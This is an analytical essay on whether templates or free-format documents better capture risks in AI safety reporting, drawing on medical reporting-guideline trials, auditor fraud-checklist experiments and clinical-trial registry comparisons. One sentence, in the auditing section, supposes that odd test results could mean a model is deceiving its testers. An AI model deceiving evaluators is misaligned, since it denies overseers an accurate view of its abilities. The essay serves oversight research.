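Symbolic compliance means producing documents and procedures that look like safety work but change little in the organisation. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may merely "go through the motions" of planning. Coglianese and Lazer add that companies have a motive to do this, because a serious plan might commit them to expensive measures. The argument depends on outsiders rewarding the document without being able to see the conduct behind it, so it is weaker when an auditor can repeat a test or inspect the records.

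Developers can complete either format without saying much, by ticking boxes in a template or by writing generalities in a free format, like the boilerplate in many company filings. The wording of a question probably matters more than the choice of format. A developer can answer "Do you monitor for misuse?" with one word. If the question is how many alerts staff reviewed last month and what they changed as a result, an empty answer is easy to spot, and an auditor can check whether a fuller one is true.

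### A worked example

The following figures are invented, but they show which quantities matter. In this example, a system has 100 real risks, and a template lists 70 of them. Developers using the template report 95% of the listed risks and 10% of the unlisted ones. With a free format, they report 60% of the listed risks and 50% of the unlisted ones. A third option adds a compulsory open section to the template, which raises the share of unlisted risks reported from 10% to 35%. The last two columns count each unlisted risk as three or six times as severe as a listed one.

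| Format | Listed risks reported | Unlisted risks reported | Total | Total if unlisted risks count 3 times | Total if they count 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 66.5 | 3 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Free format | 42 | 15 | 57 | 87 | 132 |
| Template with open section | 66.5 | 10.5 | 77 | 98 | 129.5 |

With equal weights, the plain template beats the free format because it lists most of the risks. If *s* is the share it lists, the two tie when 0.95*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*) = 0.60*s* + 0.50(1 − *s*), which gives *s* ≈ 53%. A template that lists 70% of the risks at first and loses five percentage points a year as new kinds of risk appear will fall behind the free format during its fourth year unless somebody updates it.

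Differences in severity can reverse the ranking much sooner. The free format does better than the plain template once an unlisted risk is about twice as severe as a listed one, and better than the template with an open section once it is about 5.4 times as severe. Unlisted risks might well be more severe, because companies are less likely to have safeguards against them. They might also be less severe, if drafters listed the most severe risks first.

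The example favours the combined format because it assumes that the open section takes no effort away from the listed items, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that it could. At equal weights, the combined format would lose its advantage over the plain template if reporting of listed risks fell from 95% to about 84%.

### Predictions that evidence can test

If these arguments are right, a template should make documents more complete on the items it lists, especially where readers could not otherwise tell that something was missing. Researchers can check this by comparing documents written with and without a template about the same facts.

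Writers who use a template should pay less attention to risks it doesn't list, especially when they are short of time. Experiments in which auditors overlooked warning signs missing from their checklists are relevant evidence. If attention doesn't fall, filling in the template and looking for unlisted risks may complement each other, and the main objection to templates becomes much weaker.

Templates should also become less useful as systems change. Researchers could measure this by counting how many causes of recent incidents had a field in the template that developers were using at the time.

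## Experiments on checklists and templates

Most tests of the first prediction, that a template makes documents more complete on the items it lists, come from medicine. Reports of clinical trials often leave out facts that readers need. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a sample of 616 trials. Of the trial reports, 47% did not define the main outcome, and 66% did not explain how the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments was produced.

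Medical researchers wrote reporting guidelines. CONSORT, for reports of randomised trials, dates from 1996 and had 25 items in its 2010 version. SPIRIT covers trial protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial, and ARRIVE covers experiments on animals. A trial report resembles a model report because in both, people with an interest in the result describe tests they have already run, while a protocol is closer to a monitoring plan.

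### Templates for people who are still writing

The clearest success is a writing tool called COBWEB. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) gave each of 41 master's and doctoral students the protocol of a real trial and four hours to write the methods section of the article. Each student could use COBWEB for three of the section's six parts, which a computer picked at random, and had only an empty text box for the other three.

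COBWEB also used text boxes, but above each one it showed the CONSORT item, a bullet point for every fact to include, and an example of a good answer. The bullet points depended on the treatment, so a student describing an operation had to cover anaesthesia and the care before and after surgery.

Two graders looked for facts that the researchers had listed in advance for each protocol, without knowing which parts a student had written with the tool. Parts written with the tool averaged 7.1 out of 10, and parts written without it averaged 5.0. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-point difference (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) was 1.5 to 2.7.

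The gain was uneven. Scores for the description of the trial's design rose from 2.7 to 8.1, and for randomisation from 4.6 to 8.4. There was no clear gain on blinding (who knew which treatment a patient received) or on outcomes, where students scored 6.1 with the tool and 6.4 without it. Students already did fairly well on both without the tool. A template seems to help most with facts that writers wouldn't otherwise think to mention, so the drafters of an AI template should first find out what developers leave out now.

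Barnes and colleagues also graded the articles that two leading medical journals had published about the same trials. The parts that students wrote with the tool scored 7.1, and the corresponding parts of the articles scored 5.4. Without the tool, the students did about as well as the professionals. However, the graders knew which texts were the published ones.

Some features of the experiment favour COBWEB. The researchers based both the tool and the grading on the same guideline, so students who followed the bullet points were bound to score well. Nobody graded readability. The students also worked under supervision and had no other tasks, unlike a safety team in the week before a launch. But one grading rule is worth copying. Students got full credit for pointing out that the protocol lacked a fact. An AI template could similarly accept "we did not test this" as a complete answer, which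 would give developers less reason to write something vague.

A later trial, reported in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025), recruited 130 researchers who were about to write up a health study of their own. Half received a Word document with the items of the relevant guideline built into its headings, and links to explanations. The other half received the name of the guideline and some general advice. Manuscripts in the template group fully reported 57% of the items, against 50% in the other group. But the analysis covered only 37 manuscripts, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 18, so the template may have had no benefit or a large one. The template does not seem to have put people off, because the two groups lost almost the same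 number of participants, 47 and 46 out of 65.

The study most relevant to monitoring plans is less rigorous. *Enhancing reporting through structure* (Blanco, Donadio and Cadellans-Arróniz, 2024) compared 17 trial protocols by physiotherapy students in Barcelona with 17 from the following year, when the students had a template with SPIRIT items as subheadings. Both years had a three-hour class on the same items. On average, the protocols adequately covered 6.35 of ten important items in the first year and 8.24 in the second. The study was not randomised, so the second year's students may simply have been better.

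In the first year, none of the 17 students adequately described how they would record harm to patients. With the template, eight did, but the other nine still didn't, even though it had a heading for harms. Blanco and colleagues suspect that physiotherapists don't think of their treatments as dangerous, so they see nothing to report. A developer that considers its product harmless may have the same blind spot, and a heading can at least prompt it to consider harms. The students used the template before any trial had started, when they could still add a way of recording injuries, whereas a template for a finished study can only bring out what researchers have already done.

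*The PRISMATIC project* describes a planned trial that is closer to a direct comparison of the two formats. Researchers writing systematic reviews, which summarise all the research on a question, will use either a customised template or a blank online form with links to the guidelines.

### Checklists that authors fill in afterwards

Many journals ask authors to complete a checklist after finishing the article, giving the page on which each item appears. This is easier than using a template. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) tested this approach on 1,689 manuscripts about animal experiments submitted to PLOS ONE. The journal told half of the authors that they had to send a completed ARRIVE checklist. Staff asked again if none arrived, but did not compare the checklists with the manuscripts.

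Trained graders assessed the 672 manuscripts that the journal accepted. None complied with the whole guideline. The median manuscript covered 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. The share of manuscripts that adequately described the animals' living conditions, such as food, light and temperature, rose from 52% to 74%. Hardly any manuscripts in either group adequately reported adverse events (1.8% with the checklist and 1.2% without).

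Nearly all authors in the checklist group (301 of 332) sent the required form, but the articles barely changed. Manuscripts in this group also spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six. Reporting of a few other items may have improved slightly. For example, 42% of authors in the checklist group and 29% in the other group stated whether they had assigned animals to treatments at random, but this comparison was exploratory.

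Hopewell and colleagues tested a checklist adapted to each study. CONSORT has extra modules for particular kinds of trial, such as those that assign whole clinics rather than single patients to a treatment, and authors may need several. Authors who were revising an article for one of 46 journals described their trial on a website called WebCONSORT, which combined the modules into a single list. They had to complete the list and return it to the editor. The control group saw a similar website that only helped them draw a diagram of how patients moved through the trial.

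In the 197 manuscripts analysed, authors with the customised checklist reported 51% of the most important items and the others reported 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (confidence interval −2 to 10). The checklist may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

Over a fifth of the authors who used the website chose a module that did not apply to their trial or missed one that did. Journal staff also had trouble identifying eligible manuscripts, and the researchers had to exclude 127 of the 324 in the experiment, mostly because they did not report a randomised trial. Conditional questions keep a long template manageable, as Kaplow's argument about rules for hazardous goods suggests, but they work only if people can classify their own case. For example, a provider that wrongly decides its system does not interact with other AI systems would skip every question about those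 interactions. An AI template could reduce this risk by asking simple factual questions and letting software choose the modules.

Hopewell and colleagues suggest that their list may have been too long, did not explain how to satisfy each item, and came too late. Removing the wrongly chosen modules from the analysis made little difference, so those choices don't explain the weak result.

### Reminders, experts and trained novices

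If authors ignore a checklist, reviewers might use one instead. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. Journals emailed the reviewers of some manuscripts a list of ten important reporting items, with a short description of each, and asked them to request whatever was missing. Published trial reports adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. For published protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

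Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, later read the reviews of 533 of these manuscripts to see where the effect had disappeared. Reviewers asked for clarification of 21.1% of the items with the reminder email and 13.1% without it, a difference of 8.0 percentage points. Among manuscripts that the journals published, the difference was 4.2 points. It fell to 2.6 points when the researchers counted only requests that authors had satisfied in the published article. Authors in both groups satisfied only about 55% of the requests.

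The reviewers also missed many gaps. Even with the reminder, they asked about only two of the ten items in a typical manuscript, yet more than half of the items in the published protocols were still inadequate. So a reminder can fail because reviewers overlook the gap, because they comment on a document that nobody will publish, or because the author does not act. Ramirez and colleagues recommend that journal staff make sure authors address every such request. Regulators who receive AI monitoring plans would need a similar step.

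Earlier trials at a Spanish medical journal also found little benefit from giving reviewers checklists. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines two of them, with 152 manuscripts, and reports no clear effect on the final articles, though the confidence interval does not rule out a moderate one. One of the two trials, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), also tested adding a statistician to the usual reviewers and found that this improved reporting.

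Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, relied more heavily on expertise. At the journal BMJ Open, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked eight items in 12 manuscripts and wrote specific requests to the authors. One request was to say who did not know which treatment patients received, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind". The editor sent these requests with the decision letter. Another 12 manuscripts had the usual review.

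All the authors had already submitted a completed CONSORT checklist, but their manuscripts adequately covered fewer than five of the eight items on average. After revision, the average was 7.01 with the expert's requests and 5.68 without them. After adjusting for starting scores, the expert's requests added 1.43 items (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine revised manuscripts in the expert's group achieved a full score. The only control manuscript with a full score already had one before revision.

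The trial included only 24 manuscripts, and the journal rejected six of them, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate those six final scores. The effect disappears under the least favourable assumptions, but these require every rejected control manuscript to have reached a perfect score. The 18 revised manuscripts show a larger gain, of 1.75 items.

The check took 87 minutes per manuscript, or about 11 minutes per item. At that rate, checking a model report against the 28 criteria of the STREAM checklist would take about five hours. A real check would probably take longer, because some system cards run to hundreds of pages, but it would still be little work compared with developing the model.

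Novices with a checklist can do some of the work of reviewing research reports. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) trained 119 people who had never reviewed a trial report and gave each of them one manuscript and a checklist tool. The novices detected 86% of the incompletely reported items, compared with 20% for the journals' own reviewers. The novices also checked each article against the trial's public registration to see whether the authors had changed the main outcome, which can hide a disappointing result. They caught 22 of 36 such changes, while the usual reviewers caught four.

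The comparison was not randomised, and it was somewhat unfair to the usual reviewers, who had not been asked to look for these problems. The novices also raised many more false alarms, wrongly criticising 39% of the complete items, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers. On harms, they objected to almost every manuscript, including 44 of the 48 that experts considered adequate. A checklist can make inexperienced readers much more alert, but someone has to separate the serious gaps from their other objections.

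### Why some aids worked

The table sets the main results side by side. The scales differ, so only the comparisons within a row are exact.

| Study | Help given | Stage | Documents | With help | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Boxes with detailed questions and examples | First draft | 41, each partly with the tool | 7.1 of 10 | 5.0 of 10 |
| Struthers and colleagues | Article template | First draft | 37 | 57% of items | 50% |
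| Blanco and colleagues, 2024 (not randomised) | Protocol template | First draft | 34 | 8.24 of 10 items | 6.35 |
| Hair and colleagues | Request for a completed checklist | Submission | 672 | 39.5% of items (median) | 36.8% |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Customised checklist | Revision | 197 | 51% of items | 47% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Email to reviewers | Review | 243 | 69.3% of items | 66.6% |
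| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Email to reviewers | Review | 178 | 46.1% of items | 45.6% |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2020 | An expert's specific requests | Revision | 24 | 7.01 of 8 items | 5.68 |

Several of these researchers think timing is decisive. It is easier to follow a guideline while writing a first draft than to revise a finished article to fit one. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the expert at BMJ Open succeeded at the revision stage, where WebCONSORT failed.

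The successful aids also showed authors exactly what was missing. COBWEB listed the facts to report next to an empty box, and the expert at BMJ Open wrote a sentence naming the missing fact. WebCONSORT gave authors a list of items and left them to decide whether they had covered each one. The checklists that authors had already sent to BMJ Open suggest that they are poor judges of whether their own papers are complete.

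Accountability probably mattered too. An author who wants to publish has a strong reason to answer a request in an editor's decision letter, and a student expects a supervisor to read the thesis. The PLOS ONE authors could satisfy the journal by typing page numbers into a form that nobody would compare with the article. On this evidence, if nobody competent reads a compulsory AI template, it would produce completed forms but little new information. The EU's voluntary template for monitoring plans might add even less, unless authorities ask providers about the gaps.

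Differences in study size and participants could also explain the pattern. The successful experiments were small and mostly involved students, while the clearest failures were large and involved working scientists. Small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the successful ones may overstate the benefits. COBWEB's effect is too large and precisely estimated to be due to chance, but nobody knows how much of it would remain among busy professionals.

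Even experts can disagree about whether an answer is complete. In the trial by Struthers and colleagues, two specialists needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript to resolve their disagreements. In the PLOS ONE experiment, graders agreed on whether the title named the animal species, but their agreement was no better than chance on whether the manuscript stated the unit of analysis for a statistical test. A template's questions should therefore be precise enough for two readers to judge an answer the same way. Otherwise, a regulator will find it hard to insist on a better answer.

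### Checklists and the detection of fraud

In all these trials, researchers counted items that a guideline already listed and did not measure whether authors or reviewers noticed other problems. Accounting researchers have come closer to testing this in experiments on auditors, who check companies' accounts and must estimate the risk that managers have falsified them. Audit firms have long used lists of warning signs, or red flags, such as a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit.

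Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, asked auditors to assess a company with or without a questionnaire listing warning signs of fraud. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of signs. The two groups reached similar conclusions when the company was honest. When it was fraudulent, the questionnaire made the auditors' judgement worse even though it made their work more complete, as critics of templates fear.

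Asare and Wright (2004) found a similar result in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*. Their 69 auditors studied a case of fraud, and those with a standard checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. The auditors also planned the tests they would carry out, some starting from a standard audit programme and others from nothing. Judged against a plan by fraud experts, the plans based on the standard programme were less effective. This second result is directly relevant to monitoring plans, because an audit programme also specifies what people will check, and a general-purpose one can lead them away from the checks a particular case needs.

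An experiment with one fraudulent company is limited evidence against checklists. Most companies are honest, so a tool that lowers auditors' estimates of fraud risk could make them more accurate on average and still do badly in a test where the company committed fraud. Pincus also tested an honest company and found no clear advantage from the questionnaire, which partly answers this objection. But two cases can't represent every situation auditors face, and auditing standards and checklists have changed since the 1989 and 2004 studies.

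*Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2018) reports an experiment with 55 auditors in which those who had completed a disclosure checklist were more lenient towards aggressive accounting, meaning methods that make a company's profits look too good. The checklist covers whether the accounts contain all the required notes, but not whether the accounting method is too aggressive. A reviewer who has just confirmed that an AI model report contains every required section could similarly become more willing to accept a weak argument inside one of them.

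Forms can also be prefilled. Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018), in *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments*, studied filling this year's audit file with last year's risk ratings. The old rating becomes the default, which an auditor can keep without doing anything but must justify changing. This saves time when a client's risks are stable but is dangerous when they change. A developer that starts each model report from the previous one creates the same defaults, and a new model may have abilities that make the old ratings wrong.

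Other experiments favour structure. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in *The Effect of Format and Experience on Internal Control Evaluation*, made almost the comparison at issue here. Internal controls are safeguards such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also send it. Some auditors documented a company's controls in a questionnaire and others in a free narrative, and those with the questionnaire identified more weaknesses.

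The contrast with the fraud experiments makes sense, because a missing control is a separate, familiar defect, and asking about it is often enough to reveal it. The same is true of the missing facts that Chauvin and colleagues' novices found. Recognising fraud requires an auditor to combine many ambiguous signs, some peculiar to the company, into one judgement. AI safety involves both kinds of work. A form is well suited to checking whether a monitoring plan names a person in charge, but much less suited to deciding whether odd test results mean a model is deceiving its testers.

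More interactive or narrative aids might do better at that second task. In *Reliance on Decision Aids*, Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) gave auditors no aid, a checklist, a statistical model or an expert system (a program that leads its user through a dialogue). Auditors with the expert system were better at distinguishing levels of fraud risk. In *Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development and Auditor Judgment*, Bierstaker and colleagues (2018) compared checklists with stories about fraud. A story can show how a motive, an opportunity and a false entry fit together, instead of listing them separately as a checklist does.

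### How a list can mislead

A list is meant to direct attention to its items, which is also the simplest explanation for poor results on unusual cases. Research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids, shows how strong this effect can be. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to announce certain events. They missed more of those events than people without the aid, although everyone's instruments displayed the necessary information. A paper template is less persuasive than a computer that sounds alarms, but its user may also take the absence of a question to mean there is nothing to look for. The danger will probably grow if developers have software draft answers for staff to approve.

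Irrelevant facts can also weaken the effect of relevant ones, which psychologists call dilution. Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, found that auditors' ratings of fraud risk became less extreme when the client description included details irrelevant to fraud.

Under probability theory, details that are equally common in fraudulent and honest companies should not change an auditor's estimate of the chance of fraud. Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a company is fraudulent, then finds two independent warning signs, each five times as common in fraudulent companies as in honest ones. Together the signs multiply the odds by 5 × 5, giving 25 to 20, or a probability of about 56%. Ten further facts that are equally common in both kinds of company each multiply the odds by one, so the probability stays at 56%.

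When people average their impressions, neutral facts can weaken the effect of warning signs. If an auditor scores two warning signs 9 out of 10 for suspicion and ten neutral facts 2 out of 10, including the neutral facts lowers the average from 9 to about 3.2. A long template can cause the same error if it gives one alarming test result the same space as each of dozens of routine entries. Asking developers to put the most serious findings first and explain why they matter might help.

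An auditor can have good reason to be reassured by a checklist, however. If a warning sign is common in fraudulent companies and rare in honest ones, its absence is evidence of honesty, and the auditor should lower the estimated risk of fraud. But an auditor should not be reassured by an answer that would be the same either way. For example, asking whether a developer has a safety policy doesn't help if careful and careless developers both answer yes.

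The leniency that Van Rinsum and colleagues found may have a third cause: the comfort of having completed a form. An auditor who has worked through a long form can prove they were diligent, and may then feel less need to confront the client. Dilution can't easily explain the leniency if the form concerns a different question from the one the auditor has to judge. As a simple precaution, reviewers could write down their overall judgement of a system before they check the form for completeness.

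### Testing the formats on AI documents

None of these experiments used AI documents, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned AI developers to different formats. The medical trials allow a rough correction to the worked example in the theory section, which assumed that developers reported 95% of listed risks with a template and 60% with a free format. COBWEB's scores correspond to about 71% and 50%. If the invented figures for unlisted risks stay at 10% with a template and 50% with a free format, the template has to list about 66% of all risks to match the free format, up from 53%.

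Those two figures for unlisted risks matter most and have the least evidence. Researchers could estimate them by combining the medical and accounting designs. They could give safety staff a file of test results, user complaints and incident logs for an imaginary system, with ten planted risks, six of them listed in a template. Each participant would write some sections in the template and others on a blank page, as the COBWEB students did, and graders would count how many listed and unlisted risks appeared. Other participants would then read the documents and decide whether to release the system. COBWEB needed only one afternoon from each of 41 people, so a regulator or a large developer could run such a trial before choosing a form.

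## The same clinical trial reported in a template and in an article

Clinical trials allow a larger comparison of the two formats than any of these experiments. Since 2008, many researchers have described the same trial in both a compulsory template on a public website and a journal article. Both documents cover the same patients and adverse events, so if only one gives a count of deaths, the difference can't be due to the trial itself. Audits of AI documents rarely allow this inference, because outsiders seldom know whether a developer that reports no problem had one to report. But nobody assigned the trial formats at random, and the two documents differ in more than their layout.

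### The template and the law behind it

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, even if no journal publishes them. The requirement does not cover the earliest stage of drug testing. It took effect in September 2008 for results and a year later for adverse events.

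An adverse event is any medical problem that a participant has during the trial, whatever its cause. It is serious if it kills the participant, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. The National Library of Medicine, which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, now requires three tables of harms, broken down by treatment group: all serious events, other events that affect more than 5% of any group, and deaths from any cause. A regulation called the Final Rule, in force since January 2017, added the table of deaths.

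Sponsors also fill in tables on the participants, their progress through the trial and the outcomes. Free text has strict limits, such as 500 characters to explain what happened before patients joined a group. The template has no discussion or conclusion. Staff check each entry before it becomes public.

In a journal article, the researchers interpret the results and choose which harms to describe and how. The experiments on checklists showed that many authors follow the CONSORT guideline only loosely.

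### Serious harms missing from articles

For *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2013), Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues randomly sampled 600 late-stage drug trials with results on the website and looked for the matching articles. They found 202 suitable pairs, and two reviewers checked each document for the facts other researchers would need to combine the trial with similar ones.

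The number of serious adverse events in each treatment group appeared in 99% of registry entries and 63% of articles. The registry entry had more information on serious events in 73 pairs, and the article had more in one. Registry entries were also more often complete on adverse events in general (73% against 45%), the main result (79% against 69%) and the flow of participants through the trial (64% against 48%).

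An article might omit a count of serious events because none occurred. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Tang, Ravaud and colleagues, 2015) ruled this out by sampling only trials with at least one serious event in the registry. This study also ended up with 202 matched articles. Of these, 26 did not mention serious events and four stated that there were none. The registry listed more than 10 serious events for 12 of these 30 trials, and more than 100 for six.

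Another 33 articles gave incomplete figures, for example only the events that the researchers blamed on the drug. The remaining 139 gave a number for each group, but in 44 of them it differed from the registry's. The registry's number was higher in 31 of those 44, and in 21 of the 31 it was higher by at least 30% for one or more groups. So fewer than half of the 202 articles contained the same numbers as the registry.

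The registry also published serious events sooner. Tang and colleagues estimate that the median time from a trial's completion to their publication was 22 months in the registry and 72 months in journals. The journal estimate accounts for trials whose numbers had not yet appeared in any article.

### What the template missed

The gap was even wider for one item that articles reported more often. Riveros and colleagues found that 65% of articles stated how many people researchers had assessed for eligibility, compared with 1% of registry entries. This number matters because researchers who examine 5,000 patients and enrol 300 may have picked unusually healthy ones, and the drug may be more dangerous for other patients. Likewise, a test of an AI system on 300 prompts means less if the developer first discarded 4,700 others.

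The template's table of participants starts with the number assigned to each group, so it has no field for the number of people researchers turned away. Sponsors could add this figure in a free-text box, but almost none did. Articles were also more likely than the template to show how many patients received their assigned treatment (40% against 14%).

The 5% threshold hides other harms. In a trial with 400 patients per group, a sponsor need not list a non-serious side effect that affected 20 people in each. Sponsors may use a lower threshold, but most seem to report only what the law requires. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Paladin and Pranić, 2022) compared 45 pairs of registry entries and articles about hay fever and similar allergies. The articles listed more non-serious events than the registry in 24 pairs and fewer in 12. A major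 reason for the longer lists was that many authors had chosen a lower threshold.

A general template can leave out safety information about a new kind of product, as registry entries for cancer immunotherapy trials show. Checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immunotherapy, help the immune system attack tumours but may also cause it to attack healthy organs. Karimian, Mavoungou and colleagues (2020), in *The quality of reporting general safety parameters and immune-related adverse events*, examined 34 trials of these drugs that had both an article and a registry entry. Severity grades for adverse events appeared in all 34 articles but only four registry entries. An overall rate of immune-related events appeared in 20 articles and four registry entries.

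A severity grade describes how intense a problem is, while seriousness depends on its consequences, so even a mild inflammation of the heart counts as serious if the patient has to stay in hospital. Readers need both, but most articles didn't give a total for serious events. The table combines the main findings of Riveros and colleagues with those on immunotherapy.

| Information | Trials compared | Registry entries that contain it | Articles that contain it |
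|---|---|---|---|
| Serious events in each group | 202 drug trials | 99% | 63% |
| People assigned to each group | 202 drug trials | 99% | 95% |
| People who received the assigned treatment | 202 drug trials | 14% | 40% |
| People assessed for eligibility | 202 drug trials | 1% | 65% |
| Overall rate of serious events | 34 immunotherapy trials | 100% | 24% |
| Deaths due to adverse events | 34 immunotherapy trials | 94% | 26% |
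| Severity grades | 34 immunotherapy trials | 12% | 100% |
| Overall rate of immune-related events | 34 immunotherapy trials | 12% | 59% |

The freedom of the article format helped researchers describe a danger that the template's designers had not provided for, but they did so in incompatible ways. Some listed every event that affected two or three patients, while others left out anything that affected fewer than 15%. Neither format covered serious immune-related events well, and their overall rate appeared in only three articles and two registry entries. Karimian and colleagues could compare the rates of particular types, such as serious inflammation of the bowel, for only two of the 34 trials.

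### Adding a field for deaths

The Final Rule offers a rough test of what happens when regulators add a question to a template. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (Camasso, Herring and colleagues, 2026) covers 92 trials related to knee replacement, 60 that began before the rule took effect and 32 that began afterwards. Information on deaths was missing from 23 of the earlier registry entries (38%) and only one of the later ones. The same information was missing from 87% of the earlier articles and 78% of the later ones, which the rule did not cover in either period.

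In the new field, 28 of the 32 later registry entries recorded that nobody had died, and three recorded a death. Three of the later articles also reported a death, so the articles may not have concealed any, though the published totals don't show whether these were the same three trials. Recording zero deaths is still useful, because otherwise a reader can't distinguish a trial in which nobody died from one whose authors left the deaths out. In economic models of disclosure, that uncertainty is what makes it safe to withhold bad results.

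The allergy trials followed a similar pattern. Before the rule, when the registry template had no question about deaths, researchers reported deaths, or their absence, in 17 of 35 articles but in only four of the corresponding registry entries. Afterwards, with the question included, they did so in four of ten articles and all ten registry entries.

Camasso and colleagues divided the trials by start date, but whether the rule applies depends on when a trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome (National Library of Medicine, 2024). Some of the 60 earlier trials probably had to fill in the new table too, in which case the comparison understates the table's effect.

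There is little sign that the new field improved other answers. The share of registry entries with serious events was 47% in both periods, and a seven-item score that included deaths did not clearly change when the rule took effect. The 47% is far below the 99% that Riveros and colleagues found, apparently because it covers only entries that gave the number of events, and many sponsors gave only the number of patients affected. Camasso and colleagues also report that the two documents' event counts did not match in 95% of trials, but this includes 35 trials in which neither document had a count.

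### Why registry entries were more complete

The template was only one of several differences between the documents. Sponsors have a legal duty to complete the registry entry, and when Tang and colleagues wrote, sponsors who failed to do so risked fines of up to $10,000 a day. Registry staff can also ask for corrections before they publish an entry, much as the expert at BMJ Open did with manuscripts. The gap between 99% and 63% therefore reflects the legal duty and the checks as well as the template, and a template alone would probably achieve less.

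Researchers often blame journals' length limits for information missing from articles. These limits may explain a missing table, but Paladin and Pranić point out that a sentence saying there were no serious events or deaths takes up very little room. Tang and colleagues also searched the articles' online supplements, where space is much less scarce.

Authors' incentives may matter more. An article can advance a career or help to sell a drug, and a long list of harms makes it less persuasive. But commercial motives can't explain all the omissions. In the study by Riveros and colleagues, articles reported adverse events completely for half of the industry-funded trials, but for only one of the 20 with purely academic funding. Registry entries were complete for about three-quarters of each group. Academic researchers may have paid less attention to harms, and a compulsory form seems to have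 corrected much of that, though 20 trials are a small sample.

Comparing items within the registry removes several of these confounders. The same sponsors, under the same law and checked by the same staff, almost always entered the number of people assigned to each group but almost never the number assessed for eligibility. The obvious difference is that the template required only the first number. This is good evidence that compulsory fields direct what people report, but it does not show that voluntary fields would have the same effect.

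### Completeness and accuracy

A complete registry entry can still be wrong. Tang and colleagues do not know which document had the true number of serious events when the two differed, and in 13 of those 44 cases the registry did not have the higher figure. Both numbers may be correct, because registry entries cover events from any cause, while articles often include only those attributed to the treatment. In the immunotherapy study, nine trials had the number of deaths from adverse events in both documents, and the numbers differed in seven of them.

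Fixed questions did not always make the results comparable either. In 96 of the 202 pairs, Riveros and colleagues could not check whether the main result was the same, usually because a figure was missing or the documents used different measures. For one trial, the registry entry gave patients' average final score and the article gave their average improvement. Registry entries also often gave the percentage of patients with an outcome but not the number.

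Both documents depend on what the researchers recorded during the trial, so a harm nobody noticed is missing from both. These studies can't show whether filling in the template made anyone look harder for harms. They also didn't measure whether doctors read the registry entries or treated patients differently as a result.

### Trials with no results in the registry

All these comparisons cover only trials with results in the registry, so they leave out sponsors who ignored the law. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to post them. The agency did not state which years this covers. If 99% of the other trials had complete counts of serious events, the registry would have them for about 70% of the trials that should be there. This estimate is rough because the 99% comes from an older sample of late-stage drug trials.

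Many trials are also never published in a journal. Riveros and colleagues found no article for half of the trials they searched for, and Tang and colleagues found none for 26%. Some articles may have appeared later, but until then the registry was probably the only public source of information on these trials' harms.

Entries are also often posted late. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit.

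Enforcement has been light. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary warnings between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices since 2021. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers with over 3,000 trials between them. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October.

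Europe has similar problems. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites an academic study which found that half of medicine trials in Europe were violating a new transparency law. In France, sponsors posted results in a registry within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). As with the academic articles, lack of staff or attention may be as much to blame as a wish to hide unfavourable results.

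The FDA can count missing results only because sponsors also have to register their trials. An AI regulator would similarly need a list of the systems in use to find out which had no monitoring plan.

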